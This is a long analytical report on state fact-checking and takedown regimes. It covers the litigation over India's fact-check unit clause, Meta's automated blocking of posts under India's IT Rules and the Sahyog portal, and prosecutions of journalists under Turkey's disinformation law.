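Gokhale fairly pointed out that no platform had come to court to complain, but that is what one would expect if Patel was right about the incentives, because a platform loses very little by deleting a comedian's clip. And if the government wanted only disclaimers, it could have written that into the rule, as Singapore's correction orders expressly do.

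A large platform would probably have used automated matching to comply, which would have applied the unit's mistakes to every copy of a post.

### The government as judge in its own cause

Patel found that the clause made the government a judge in its own cause. The author had no right to a hearing, to reasons or to see the evidence. A user could complain to the platform's grievance officer, who would not have the material the unit had relied on. The central government appoints all three members of the committee that heard the next appeal, although two must be independent.

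Gokhale rejected this objection for several reasons. The Supreme Court has held that people are not biased merely because the government appointed them. Checking claims about government business requires access to government data, so the staff would naturally be insiders. The unit would only identify content, and a court would make the final decision. She also considered it too early to allege bias because nobody had yet written the unit's charter.

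These are good reasons not to presume that officials are dishonest, but they do not address the method. An honest official who consults only government records, and then asks the ministry, will repeat any mistake the ministry has made. Patel gave the example of the Covid-19 pandemic, when the government's figures for deaths and vaccinations differed from those reported by others. The outside figures would fail such a check even if everyone in the unit were impartial.

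The promise of a final court ruling also offers less protection than it appears to. Gokhale wrote that a user could enforce the user agreement against the platform. A comedian who wanted to dispute a government verdict would therefore have to sue a technology company over its terms of service, and the unit that reached the verdict might not be a party to the case.

Both sides agreed that the government knows its own business well. Gokhale thought this made it the natural body to identify false claims. Patel replied that every citizen and institution could claim the same knowledge of their own affairs. The State Bank of India presumably has accurate information about itself, but it has no power to declare posts about its business false.

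### Vague words

The clause did not define "fake", "false" or "misleading". The existing unit's definition of "misleading" includes content that is partly true or relies on "selective presentation of facts or figures". Anyone who argues about the economy, including ministers, chooses which years to compare. Patel considered "misleading" entirely subjective. He also noted that the government had described the terms as capable of "mathematical precision" while urging an "elephant test", for things that are hard to describe but easy to recognise.

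Gokhale gave the words their dictionary meanings. She reasoned that something fake does not exist, so a claim about a policy that no ministry ever adopted leaves nothing to interpret. On her reading, the rule would not cover satire or discussion of real policies, however hostile. This reasoning works very well for forged circulars and invented schemes, but much less well for "misleading", because a misleading statement is often made up of true ones. Mehta suggested that "misleading" covered only what was fake or false, and Patel answered that this would amount to striking the word out.

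In one of his examples, a foreign newspaper uses statistics to criticise India's performance and the government disputes them. In another, Indian newspapers cover an overseas report that accuses a company of manipulating its share price, and the government calls the information fake. It would be unclear whether the government was denying that the report existed or that its allegations were true. The Online Citizen met the same difficulty in Singapore when it relayed a rights group's account of executions.

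The phrase "business of the Central Government" was no clearer. Mehta pointed to the constitution's lists of central powers, but Patel observed that the lists end with a catch-all entry and that the bureau's corrections already covered a vast number of subjects. Gokhale did not think this vagueness invalidated the clause. She reasoned that the government is best placed to supply correct facts about its own business, and that the clause applied only to people who knew their statements were false. But even if the government has the best facts, an author still cannot tell which subjects the phrase covers, and her second reason fails if she was wrong about intent.

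### Unequal treatment

The clause applied to online content but not to print. The government could not use it against a newspaper that printed an article disputing official poverty figures, but if the paper posted the same article on its social media page, the platform would be at risk for hosting it. Patel called this the decisive test, reasoning that material lawful in print should not become removable because someone has put it online.

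The best argument for a stricter standard online is that falsehoods travel further and faster there, a point Gokhale stressed in describing deepfakes and the danger to public order. Patel relied on earlier Supreme Court rulings that a wider audience does not reduce the right to speak. The speed of social media is a good reason for the government to respond quickly there, but it doesn't explain why the same sentence should face a stricter standard of truth online than offline.

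The clause also protected only the central government. False claims about state governments, companies or private people still fell under the older wording, which required knowledge and intent. Patel saw no reason why the central government deserved more protection from deepfakes than film actors or cricketers did. He added that the government has the loudest voice in the country and can even shut down the internet in a region.

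Gokhale denied that the government received special treatment. She described the unit as another complainant, to which platforms owed the same effort they owed any user. That would mean a platform could examine the unit's verdict and reject it, but Patel found no such power in the rule.

### Whether falsity is enough

Article 19 of the Indian constitution lists the grounds on which the state may restrict speech: India's sovereignty and territorial unity, national security, good relations with other countries, public order, public morals, contempt of court, defamation and incitement to crime. Neither falsehood nor the general public interest is on the list. Patel held that the clause restricted statements simply for being false, without linking them to any of these harms. A fabricated story that called for communal violence might well fall under public order, but the ground for restricting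 it would be the risk of violence, not its falsity.

The government argued that citizens have a constitutional right to true information, which the state must protect. Patel rejected the idea that the government's job is "to keep citizens from falling into error" and thought that citizens had the duty to keep the government from error. A right to true information would be very hard to limit, because a government could invoke it against any inaccurate sentence.

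Gokhale thought that free speech did not include knowingly spreading falsehoods. In *Shreya Singhal* (2015), the Supreme Court had read one of the provisions under which platforms lose safe harbour as covering only unlawful acts connected with the listed grounds. She applied the same limit to the new clause, so that a platform would risk losing safe harbour only if the content also threatened something on the list.

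That limit would have removed much of the danger, but it would also have made the clause largely redundant, since section 69A of the Act already lets the government block content on security and public-order grounds. Officials who use that section must record their reasons, and a review committee can reverse a blocking order. The new clause required neither reasons nor review, so a platform told that content was "misleading" would not have known whether officials had considered public order.

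The simplest objection was that the measure was unnecessary. Patel thought the corrections the bureau was already publishing were enough. He accepted that the government may contradict any statement as strongly as it wishes, and objected only to its removing the statements it disputes.

Gokhale replied that courts should not strike down a rule because somebody might abuse it. She called the petitioners' fears justified, but wanted them to return to court if the unit abused its power. Judges have good reason to be cautious about rules that nobody has yet applied. However, people who fear the unit's verdict may keep quiet, leaving no abuse for a court to examine. The government had also gone almost ten months without publishing guidelines for the unit.

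### The deciding opinion and the appeal

In March 2024 the tie-breaking judge, Atul Chandurkar, sided with the government on whether it could go ahead before the final ruling. On 20 September Chandurkar ruled against the government on the main question. Gupta (2024) compares the three opinions in *Judgment Matrix* and records that Chandurkar agreed with Patel on free speech and held that enforcing a "right to truth" went beyond the permitted restrictions. ThePrint's *Bombay HC's 'tie-breaker judge' strikes down amendments* reports that Chandurkar also found that the amendment breached the rights to equality and personal liberty and failed the proportionality test.

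Six days later, in *Kunal Kamra v Union of India* (2024), a two-judge bench of the Bombay High Court recorded the majority view and struck down the clause. Gokhale, who had opposed that result, sat on the bench.

The government appealed 400 days late. In March 2026 the Supreme Court excused the delay and agreed to hear the case, but refused to suspend the ruling, as the Free Press Journal's *SC To Examine Centre's Appeal* reports. Mehta told the judges that the government did not intend to "block content completely". Chief Justice Surya Kant expressed alarm at how some platforms behave, citing fake messages about the army, and asked whether the current system places any real obligations on them.

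Arvind Datar, a lawyer for one of the respondents, said that platforms had already removed the problematic content cited by the government, under existing rules. If he is right, the clause would mainly have affected material that those rules do not restrict. The Chief Justice's concern about platforms is reasonable, but Parliament could impose duties on them without letting a government office judge claims about the government.

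### What the unit can still do

The ruling did not affect the unit's ordinary work, some of which leads to removals. During Operation Sindoor, India's military operation against Pakistan in May 2025, staff searched social media in real time for fake images, edited videos and misleading stories about the armed forces. They sent the platforms links to posts they had checked, "for appropriate action", according to the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting's *Efficacy of Various Media Units* (2025). The ministry also ordered the blocking of more than 1,400 web addresses. It described the content as false or misleading anti-India news, communally sensitive material mainly from accounts in Pakistan, and incitement against the armed forces.

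The case for speed is strongest in wartime, when a faked video of an attack can cause panic within minutes. But the ministry did not say how many of the 1,400 addresses the unit had checked, or how many carried reporting by Indian journalists. Because the unit belongs to the ministry that issued the blocking orders, a platform that receives a link from it has good reason to treat the message as more than a suggestion, even without rule 3(1)(b)(v).

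## India: takedown orders carried out by machine

The 2024 ruling prevented the Indian government from giving its fact-check unit's verdicts legal force. But under rule 3(1)(d), a broader power in the same IT Rules, officials can have a post removed if they consider it unlawful, without deciding whether it is true. In 2026 software took over much of the work of carrying out these orders, and the number of items Facebook and Instagram restricted in India rose about 130-fold.

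### From an officer's request to a missing post

For years only the courts and the IT and broadcasting ministries could order platforms to remove content, and only on narrow grounds such as national security and public order, according to Vengattil and Kalra's *What is Modi’s automated takedown law* (2026). In 2023 the government allowed central and state agencies, including the police, to send platforms notices about content that breaks any law. The home ministry launched Sahyog, an online portal for sending these notices, in October 2024.

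An authorised officer enters a post's web address on Sahyog, which sends it to the platform. Officials call the message an "intimation", but a platform that fails to act on it quickly can lose safe harbour under section 79(3)(b) of the IT Act, so in practice it works as a takedown order.

An amendment that took effect on 20 February 2026 cut the time platforms have to comply with takedown orders from 36 hours to three. *India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court* (Sinha, 2026) explains that it also changed rule 4(4). Large platforms previously had to "endeavour" to use automated tools, but they must now use them to find and block anything "exactly identical" to material already removed under rule 3(1)(d). An order against one post therefore also requires them to keep searching for copies. The amended rules also require "appropriate human oversight" and periodic reviews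 of the tools for accuracy and bias.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has linked its systems directly to Sahyog. The government confirms the link and says that Meta asked for it in 2025, before the three-hour rule existed. According to Alt News' *Meta bans posts by Indian Youth Congress, Aam Aadmi Party* (2026), the *Indian Express* reported in August 2026 that posts flagged through the link can disappear without separate review by Meta's staff. The claim about staff review rests on press reports, but Meta itself says that India is one of a "limited" number of countries where it has to restrict content automatically and at scale.

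X reportedly refuses police orders against posts it considers lawful, while Meta restricts the posts at once, according to The Wire's *India Now Among Countries Where Facebook, Instagram Can Automatically Restrict Content*. If so, companies can still check orders before obeying them, but they risk losing safe harbour each time they refuse.

### What the figures count

Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India between January and June 2026, up from 41,357 in the previous six months and 1,090 in the second half of 2022, according to Fathima Zahra H's *Meta’s content restrictions in India surge 131-Fold to 54.4 Lakh* (2026) (a lakh is 100,000). If almost all of the 5.44 million came after the new rules took effect on 20 February, Meta restricted about as many items per day, on average, as it had in the whole previous half-year.

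Meta attributes the increase to automated detection of "100% identical copies", not to more orders. The *Indian Express* counted roughly 180,000 orders to Instagram and Facebook between March and July, which implies about thirty restrictions per order. That is a rough estimate because the two counts cover different months and a few viral clips may account for most of the copies.

Only Indonesia had more restrictions, with 20.6 million, and Meta says that over 20 million of those concerned gambling. India's restrictions covered a wider range of material, including online gaming, threats to national sovereignty, gender-based harassment, communal hostility and AI-generated depictions of public figures, which could be satire as easily as fraud.

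There is less information about other companies. Google received requests covering more than 65,000 items in India in the same half-year, its highest total ever, but does not report how it uses automated tools there. X has not published recent figures.

On 20 August the Press Information Bureau's Fact Check Unit published government figures showing that agencies sent platforms about 298,000 web addresses between March and July. The states sent 244,000 of these, or 82 per cent (Mishra 2026, *Govt sought removal of 2.44 lakh URLs in five months*). The unit added that most of the content reported over the past two years by the Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre, a central government body, involved international financial fraud, child sexual abuse material and offences against women and children.

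The statement about fraud and child abuse covers only the addresses that the Centre sent. There were about 51,000 of these, roughly a sixth of the total.

For that sixth, the case for speed and automation is good. People can lose savings to a fake investment advert every hour it stays up, and an abuse image is illegal wherever it appears, so software that removes every copy makes few mistakes about context. The government also has reason not to leave the job to Meta alone, as it has served the company with a notice over alleged child abuse material in paid Instagram adverts, according to Mathrubhumi (2026). But rule 3(1)(d) applies the same deadline and matching to content that breaks any law, including speech laws, where context often decides whether a post is illegal.

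Much of the work against child abuse material happens outside this system. Meta acted on 5.3 million pieces of child exploitation content in India in the first half of 2026, according to The New Indian Express' *5.3 million child exploitation content pieces acted on in India* (2026). That count is separate from the 5.44 million, which covers restrictions under Indian law and excludes removals under Meta's own rules. Worldwide, Meta found more than 97 per cent of such material proactively.

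*Blocked, never told why*, by Surya and Usmani, reports that SFLC.in, an Indian digital-rights group, found that most of the content taken down after the 2026 youth protests was political. SFLC.in's evidence has the opposite bias to the government's, because a fraudster who loses an advert is unlikely to complain to a rights group. Its records therefore show that political removals happen, but not what share of all removals they make up. The government could settle that by publishing the states' orders by subject.

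### The Cockroach Janta Party

In May 2026 Chief Justice Surya Kant called unemployed young people "cockroaches". The backlash produced a satirical movement, the Cockroach Janta Party ("janta" means "people"), whose Instagram page attracted about 25 million followers, more than any Indian political party has. The movement led student protests over leaked exam papers and demanded that the education minister resign, as Iyer (2026) recounts in *Meta Streamlines State Censorship in India with Automated Takedowns*.

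Instagram was especially important to these protests because sections of the mainstream press gave them little coverage. Alt News' *Government orders trigger sweeping Instagram censorship days after CJP protest* calls it the main channel for participants and the public to follow events. After a march on 20 July, Instagram made the party's account temporarily unavailable in India. The party's founder, Abhijeet Dipke, blamed Prime Minister Narendra Modi and shared a screenshot of the notice, which mentioned only a "legal request". The minister resigned five days after the march.

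Instagram also restricted reels of police action against the students posted by journalists, news outlets and student activists. In October a second protest called for the resignation of the Chief Election Commissioner over a revision of the voter rolls that could remove 130 million people. The government cancelled trains and shut down mobile internet in central Delhi, and police detained thousands. On the day of the protest, the IT ministry asked Meta to ensure its recommendation algorithms did not over-expose users to "a single or limited set of narratives".

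The next day Instagram restricted a reel, viewed more than 11 million times, of a woman clinging to a pole while police officers tried to detain her. *Now, Meta restricts reportage on Delhi Police crackdown on protesters* (Ali, 2026) reports that four news outlets and two independent journalists also had protest coverage restricted. By mid-October SFLC.in had recorded more than 200 posts taken down in connection with the protests. According to its report *Silencing Digital Dissent* (2026), the restrictions affected journalists, opposition politicians and activists, and users had been documenting violations and sharing jokes and memes.

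The orders are secret, so it is hard to prove that officials targeted the movement. Outsiders cannot tell whether an officer filed an order against the reel or software matched it with something else. The best evidence comes from an anonymous senior official, who told the *Indian Express* that a significant share of the orders, particularly those to Instagram, came while the protests were gathering momentum. A busy protest movement may also attract some posts that really are unlawful. But a genuine recording of an attempted arrest has nothing to do with fraud or child abuse, the categories the government cited in its defence.

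People other than opposition supporters have also been affected. In March, Newslaundry's *Takedown orders surge on Meta amid crackdown on posts mocking Modi* (2026) described two right-wing Instagram accounts, each with more than 200,000 followers, that had become unavailable in India without explanation. Both had recently criticised new equity regulations for universities. RSF's *Video report on land earmarked for a data centre disappears from Instagram* (2026) describes the removal of a journalists' report on a subject unconnected with party politics. Like the protest posts, the accounts and the report were inconvenient to some public authority, but a handful of publicised examples cannot show how common such cases are.

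### A "misleading" verdict on a report about automation

According to the *Indian Express* report that disclosed Meta's link to Sahyog, Instagram, Facebook and YouTube received about 195,000 takedown orders between March and July, or one every 68 seconds. In the year to October 2025, Sahyog had carried only 2,312 orders to 19 platforms, as Dureja notes in *1 takedown order every 68 seconds*.

On 20 August the Fact Check Unit called the report misleading. According to News On AIR's *Govt debunks article claiming content blocks surged during Delhi protests* (2026), the unit objected to the claims that Meta had automated its blocking to meet the three-hour limit and that blocks had surged during the Delhi protests.

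The unit had a point about the first claim. If Meta set up the link in 2025, the rule that the government introduced in February 2026 was not the reason, although the link may well be what allows Meta to meet the deadline now. The unit's figures also usefully corrected news outlets that had attributed all the orders to the central government.

The unit's answer to the second claim was much weaker. A single total for five months cannot show whether orders rose in June and July. Weekly figures would, and the government runs the portal that holds them. The unit's total was also higher than the newspaper's, though the two are not directly comparable because the unit's covered more platforms. Its total of 298,000 addresses in five months averages one every 44 seconds.

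In its report on the verdict, the state broadcaster's News On AIR said agencies had sent "over two URLs", evidently leaving out the word "lakh". The Press Trust of India's report, which Mishra edited, gives the unit's figure as about 2.98 lakh (298,000).

The unit also argued that the volume of posts makes it difficult for human moderators to check everything. Business Today's *India seeks takedown of nearly 3 lakh social media posts* (2026) reports the unit's calculation that Meta's roughly 600 million Indian users produce 78,703 pieces of content every 68 seconds, and its view that it is reasonable to expect one of them to be unlawful. The unit thus accepts the newspaper's rate and defends it as low. The rate may be low, but that does not answer the concern that nobody at Meta checks whether an order is justified.

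The Press Information Bureau's website defines "misleading" information as involving an intention to deceive or mislead. The unit's verdict was therefore an accusation of dishonesty against a newspaper, and nothing in the unit's reported reply supports it.

In November, Meta's figure of 5.44 million restrictions confirmed automated blocking on a very large scale. The figure does not show whether blocking surged during the protests, because it covers only the period up to 30 June and the students began their sit-in in early June. It also mainly reflects the search for copies, whereas the newspaper had described how Meta processes the orders themselves.

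The verdict did fairly little damage because it had no legal force. On 24 August Alt News set out the newspaper's claims and the government's reply in the same article, so readers could compare them. Under the clause that the Bombay High Court struck down, a platform hosting the newspaper's article would have risked its safe harbour because the government had rejected a report about its own takedown orders.

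### The Prime Minister's video

Facebook also restricted a selfie video that Prime Minister Modi shared on 23 July, in which he promised young people strict action against exam leaks. Meta restored it after a few hours, apologised and blamed an error by AI-powered content filters, according to ThePrint.

By 29 July Meta had told the IT ministry that posts by the Prime Minister and other prominent accounts would receive additional oversight, as Hindustan Times' *Meta writes to govt, assures stricter checks for prominent accounts* (2026) reports. A week later a parliamentary committee warned that Meta could lose safe harbour unless its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, apologised, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta warned of ‘safe harbour’ protection loss over Modi reel row* (2026).

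Officials then met Meta executives between 5 and 10 August and told them not to let AI decide removals alone, according to unnamed officials cited in Business Standard's *Need a human touch* (2026). They said Meta had trained its systems to look only for "static" keywords. As an example, they said the software had removed a government department's post about the extradition of "pro-Khalistan" fugitives, supporters of a separate Sikh state, because of that one word.

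The officials were right about the problem, but their own ministry's rules give platforms three hours to act and require automated tools. Platforms could partly meet both demands. Meta received about 1,200 orders a day, by the *Indian Express* count, and a company of its size could pay people to read them, though checking tens of thousands of matched copies a day would be far harder. Meta has not publicly explained the fault that caught Modi's video, so it is unclear whether the filter had anything to do with government orders.

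Extra checks for prominent accounts protect the people who need them least. A prime minister's office can get a post restored within hours, but Raman Kumar, an Instagram user in Delhi, told Surya and Usmani of having no way to appeal. Kumar's restricted video argued that a bill reserving seats for women might not help women from disadvantaged castes and tribes. Meta also has more reason to protect the Prime Minister's posts than Kumar's. It risks losing its safe harbour if it leaves up a post that an officer has reported. A parliamentary committee has now threatened it for taking down the Prime Minister's post, but it faces no comparable threat for removing Kumar's.

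### Birthday greetings and wedding invitations

Rule 4(4) covers only exact copies, but some of the posts that Meta has restricted are hard to explain as copies. Between 29 September and 23 November, Meta restricted posts by members of the Indian Youth Congress, the youth wing of the main opposition party. They included birthday wishes between party workers, a wedding invitation and a tribute to a former prime minister. The posts share only the name or photograph of Rahul Gandhi, the leader of the opposition, according to the court petition described in Webindia123's *Youth Congress leader moves Delhi HC against IT rules provision*. Meta blocked a post about Gandhi's lecture at the University of Chicago and restored it the same day.

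The petition alleges that Meta uses Gandhi's name and photographs as keywords, and Alt News suspects that it does the same with other terms. Instagram repeatedly removed an Alt News post that mentioned Burhan Wani, a Kashmiri militant, and restricted a fact-check that contained the word "Khalistani". Searches for Wani's name on Instagram returned nothing. Alt News asked Meta whether it keeps a list of banned words and had received no reply when it published its article. The officials' complaint about "static" keywords gives some support to these claims, though it concerned Meta's general moderation and came from a party to the dispute.

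Some of the cases may have a more innocent explanation, which is that Meta matches individual images and clips instead of whole posts. If an order once covered a post containing a widely shared photograph of Gandhi, every later post with the same file would count as an identical copy, even a birthday greeting. This would fit Meta's statement about "100% identical copies", but it would not explain the removal of a post with a new photograph. Meta could resolve the matter by disclosing what its software compares. So far it has described the system as an "unprecedented" technical effort that it is still refining.

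Errors are also hard to trace to anyone. In May, Meta blocked a reel showing Gandhi with C. Joseph Vijay, the new chief minister of Tamil Nadu, and cited the IT Rules. After public criticism it restored the reel, and the IT ministry said the mistake was Meta's. Meta told the Congress party at a closed meeting in the autumn that it was only following Indian law. A user who receives a notice about an "automated system" cannot tell whether to challenge Meta or the ministry.

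### The challenges in court

The rules do not require anyone to tell users about takedown orders, but in October 2026 a High Court held that notifying the people affected is essential to natural justice, the basic principles of fair procedure (Hindustan Times, *In spotlight after HC ruling*, 2026). Without notice, a user does not know which authority complained or which law it relied on, and so cannot show that the order is mistaken.

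The notices to the Youth Congress members, some of which came after the ruling, gave no order or reason. Practice varies between platforms, and X did name the IT ministry as the source of the request when it restricted a satirical post by the film critic Prashanth Rangaswamy. A freedom-of-information request about notices sent through Sahyog went unanswered, according to Surya and Usmani, and only one police station in Delhi replied to similar questions.

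Returning to the older blocking power, section 69A of the IT Act, would not be enough to fix this. The Supreme Court upheld that section in 2015 partly because of its safeguards, including a chance for affected speakers to be heard. But in early 2026, X told users blocked under section 69A that it could give no further information "due to legal restrictions", according to Verfassungsblog's *Blocked Without Explanation* (2026).

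The challenges to Sahyog have moved slowly. X, which calls it a "censorship portal", has taken the government to the Karnataka High Court. Kunal Kamra, the comedian who defeated the fact-check clause, and the lawyer Haresh Jagtiani petitioned the Bombay High Court. That court adjourned both petitions on 11 September without setting a new date, as Benwal (2026) reports in *Bombay High Court Adjourns Sine Die Petition Filed By Kunal Kamra*.

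Two newer cases in the Delhi High Court challenge the compulsory use of automated tools. LiveLaw, a legal news site, sued after Instagram took down its reels about Supreme Court proceedings, and on 19 November the court formally asked for a response. On 25 November Manu Jain, the Youth Congress's social media head, sued Meta and two ministries. Jain argues that rule 4(4) exceeds the powers in the IT Act and allows blocking without the safeguards that the Supreme Court relied on in 2015. Jain also challenges the ministry's October advisories and asks the court to make the government and Meta produce the orders or keyword criteria behind the restrictions.

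The government can argue that platforms may refuse an order and defend the post in court. That argument has some merit for a single notice, which a lawyer can read, but is much weaker for rule 4(4), because a matching tool acts on each new copy before anyone has considered its context.

Meta opposed Jain's petition on 3 December, and the court adjourned the case until 18 January. Several states hold elections in early 2027, and the Congress party says the restrictions could cut it off from voters before then.

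## Turkey: a presidential fact-checking centre and a disinformation law

Turkey has both a government fact-check unit and a law that can send people to prison for spreading false information. The unit, the Centre for Countering Disinformation, is part of the Presidency's Directorate of Communications, whose English pages call it the Centre for Combating Disinformation. It publishes bulletins that pair claims from social media with an official verdict. Prosecutors and courts enforce the law, Article 217/A of the Penal Code. As in India, where judges refused to give a state unit's verdicts legal force, the definition of the offence does not mention the Centre. Journalists still go to jail for reports that officials call false. The Centre now also offers its verdicts to AI developers as data.

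### The offence and the promises

Parliament adopted Article 217/A on 13 October 2022, and it took effect five days later. It sets a penalty of one to three years in prison for publicly spreading false information about the country's internal or external security, public order or public health. According to *Journalist İsmail Arı formally arrested on ‘disinformation’ charges* (2026), from the independent Turkish news site bianet, the statement must also be capable of disturbing public peace, and the person must have acted "solely with the intention of creating anxiety, fear or panic among the public".

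If the woman in the invented example was wrong about the tap water but wanted to warn her neighbours, she would not have committed this offence. As written, Turkey's offence is narrower than Singapore's, which covers anyone who makes a statement that they have reason to believe is false and that is likely to reduce confidence in the government.

The government relied on this narrowness when it defended the bill. Bekir Bozdağ, then justice minister, said that the article would apply to acts aimed at disrupting social peace, not to acts aimed at an individual, according to *2026 Censorship Law Cases* (2026) by the Media and Law Studies Association (MLSA), a Turkish group that defends journalists and sends observers to their trials. His examples were the Gezi Park protests of 2013 and two later waves of unrest linked to the Kurdish conflict, so people who had reported on those events may still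 have felt at risk.

Supporters of the bill also told rights defenders that journalists would not face prosecution unless their reporting caused concern, fear or panic, according to Özgür Öğret, the Turkey representative of the Committee to Protect Journalists (2026). That promise offered journalists less protection than the law does. It would not cover an accurate report about a contaminated reservoir that caused fear, but the law protects the journalist because the report is true and was not meant to cause panic.

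A week before the vote, the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, found the bill's terms too vague for citizens to know what it would forbid. It also saw no convincing need for a new offence and considered the prison term disproportionate.

Opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to annul the article, but a majority refused in November 2023. The majority considered the elements of the offence clear and stressed that all of them must be present for an offence to exist. The court's president, Zühtü Arslan, dissented and warned of a "monopoly on truth". According to MLSA, the dissenters shared a concern about good faith, because the safeguards depended on how officials would read the text. The majority's reasoning therefore protects people only if prosecutors and judges check every element before they jail someone.

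### Who faces the charge

The most widely cited count comes from Veriler Ne Diyor, a data-journalism outlet, which found that 83 journalists had faced the accusation 114 times since October 2022, according to bianet. The total comprises 54 investigations, 39 court cases, 11 detentions (police custody) and 10 arrests (jail before trial). Prosecutors dropped 41 of the 54 investigations. *Turkey*, a joint statement by the International Press Institute and other press-freedom groups, attributes the figures to news reports, so the count probably misses cases that no outlet covered.

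The Turkish Journalists' Union's *Press Freedom Report 2025-2026* (Ergin and Coşkun, 2026) counts 113 investigations of 88 journalists up to about April 2026, although another page gives 110. Prosecutors closed 49 and took 29 to court. Fifteen of those cases ended in acquittal, 12 were still running, one conviction was overturned on appeal, and one journalist received a suspended sentence. The union draws on public sources, its members' requests for help and its lawyers' monitoring of courts.

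The two counts give similar numbers of journalists but differ on some outcomes. Ergin and Coşkun record one sentence that still stands, whereas bianet names two people with ten-month sentences, Yüsra Batıhan and Sedef Kabaş. Batıhan had posted that the state disaster agency was obstructing reporters and seizing aid after the February 2023 earthquakes. Kabaş had attributed a forecast of steep post-election rises in energy prices to the central bank's governor.

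MLSA sent observers to court, and between 2024 and 2026 they filled in forms on more than 1,060 hearings. A keyword search found 39 hearings that involved Article 217/A, from more than 21 cases. Journalists were defendants in over 72 per cent of the cases. Based on the names in MLSA's lists, courts acquitted 20 people, including 11 leaders of the Istanbul Bar Association, and gave eight people deferred sentences.

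MLSA had earlier found that prosecutors investigated 4,590 people in the law's first two years, while at least 65 journalists had faced investigation by February 2025. By that measure, journalists made up fewer than 2 per cent of those investigated, so the 72 per cent figure does not show that most people accused under the law are journalists. Journalists dominate the monitored trials largely because MLSA exists to defend them and attends their hearings. Most of the other people investigated presumably wrote social media posts that no reporter covered, and none of the three counts shows what happened to them.

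Even so, the monitored defendants include some prominent critics outside journalism. Nasuh Mahruki, a former head of the search-and-rescue association AKUT, spent about two weeks in jail in 2024 over posts about electronic voting and later received a deferred sentence of almost a year. In March 2026 a court gave deferred sentences to two former executives of TÜSİAD, the country's main business association, for spreading misleading information and attempting to influence the judiciary.

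### Punishment without a final conviction

MLSA concludes that the trial itself is the punishment. Even defendants who win spend months or years under threat of jail, pay a lawyer and may lose work. Those who lose usually receive a deferred sentence, which stays off their criminal record if they commit no new offence for five years. This gives journalists a strong reason to avoid the subject that led to the sentence.

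The police stage also burdens journalists. According to Ergin and Coşkun, police detained journalists 20 times on this charge in the year to April 2026, and only three were released without conditions after giving a statement. Courts jailed two, put one under house arrest and imposed conditions on the other 14, such as travel bans and regular visits to a police station. In an earlier case, according to bianet, a court ordered a journalist to read two books on the limits of press freedom and write a summary.

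This is good evidence that the process hurts the people who go through it, but weaker evidence that other journalists keep quiet, because none of these studies measured how many stories reporters dropped. The best evidence that they do keep quiet comes from interviews in *Dezenformasyon Yasası'nın yereldeki yüzü* (Korkut, 2026), where local journalists said that they feel the pressure more in small towns and that it continues after an investigation closes. Reporters in small towns also have to deal every week with the officials who complain about them.

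After a ceremony for veterans in Iğdır, eastern Turkey, in September 2025, Sebahattin Yum of the İhlas News Agency published a report headlined "An umbrella for the governor, none for the veterans". The governor complained, and police detained Yum for spreading misleading information, then released the reporter after taking a statement. Even if the report were false, it is hard to see how it could threaten security, public order or public health.

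Prosecutors drop most investigations under the law, courts often acquit, and the union knows of no journalist with a final conviction. A defender of the law could fairly cite this record, but it is becoming less reassuring. On 14 April 2026, according to IPI, one Istanbul court sentenced Murat Ağırel and Barış Pehlivan to 15 months each for comments on a television broadcast about trade with Israel. Another sentenced Zafer Arapkirli to two and a half years for a post condemning attacks on Alawite settlements in Syria. Ağırel and Pehlivan stayed free because they could appeal, and MLSA still lists all three cases as ongoing.

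### Reports that turned out to be true

Falsity is only one element of the offence, but it should be the easiest to check before a prosecution starts. The Stockholm Center for Freedom, a rights group founded by Turkish exiles, reports in *Turkey’s disinformation law used to charge at least 83 journalists since 2022* that in the year after the February 2023 earthquakes, at least 14 journalists faced the charge over reporting from the region. One had reported unrest in a prison after the earthquake, and official correspondence confirmed the report during the trial.

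The state therefore held papers that supported the journalist while its prosecutors were arguing that the report was false. The prosecutors could have asked for those papers before bringing the charge. The case also shows a danger in treating an early official denial as proof, since officials in a disaster may not yet know what has happened in their own buildings, or may not want to admit it.

In a more recent case, prosecutors opened an investigation in October 2026 of Gülnur Saydam, a reporter at the newspaper *Cumhuriyet*, for disinformation and defamation. Saydam had written about the sale of land that residents used as a road in Esenler, a district of Istanbul. The municipality, which the ruling party runs, had already confirmed the sale in writing (Stockholm Center for Freedom, *Turkish journalist faces disinformation investigation over land sale confirmed by municipality*, 2026). The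 prosecutors may object to some detail in the article other than the sale.

Fatih Ergin, news coordinator of the newspaper *Nefes*, posted a wrong description of a dead doctor's professional background and corrected it about 90 minutes later. Ergin was already in jail when prosecutors brought an indictment seeking up to four and a half years in prison, according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Jailed Turkish journalist faces up to 4.5 years* (2026). A law against misinformation should encourage quick corrections. The correction is also evidence that Ergin did not intend to spread panic, because a person who wanted panic would have left the error up.

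### İsmail Arı's two arrests

İsmail Arı, a reporter at the left-wing daily *BirGün*, has faced the charge more often than any other journalist in the Veriler Ne Diyor count. By March 2026 prosecutors had investigated him four times and dropped each case, and a court had acquitted him in a fifth. On 21 March police detained him in the northern province of Tokat, where he was visiting family for a religious holiday, and a judge in Ankara jailed him the next day.

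The case concerned his reporting on alleged embezzlement of 630 million lira at the Yunus Emre Foundation, a public cultural body, and his posts about the state's selection interviews for judges and prosecutors. Arı replied that the information had long been public. In mid-May prosecutors indicted him for disinformation and breach of confidentiality, and he faced up to six years in prison, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *CPJ joins 15 other organizations urging Turkey to release reporter İsmail Arı* (2026). The two charges are hard to reconcile if they concern the same report, because confidentiality rules protect real information. The court released him at the first hearing on 5 June, after 75 days in detention.

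The second arrest followed a complaint by Ebubekir Şahin, the chief executive of Türk Telekom and former head of RTÜK, the broadcasting regulator. Şahin had once posted about attending an event with Osman Nacar, whose name later came up in an investigation into investment funds. Arı reposted that post alongside a *Cumhuriyet* report. Police detained Arı on 20 October 2026, and a judge jailed him the next day as a flight risk, although he had gone to the police station himself.

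Prosecutors sought up to five years and four months in prison for İsmail Arı over two posts, on charges of spreading misleading information and insult. According to *Court rules for acquittal and release of İsmail Arı* (Taşkıran, 2026), the indictment accused him of distorting the truth and failing to verify the reliability of his source. At the hearing on 19 November, Arı answered that his source was Şahin, the man who had complained. The court acquitted him of both charges. *İsmail Arı cezaevinden çıktı, yaşadıklarını anlattı* (2026), from Samanyolu Haber, an outlet critical of the government, adds that the prosecutor at the hearing had also found the elements of the offence missing.

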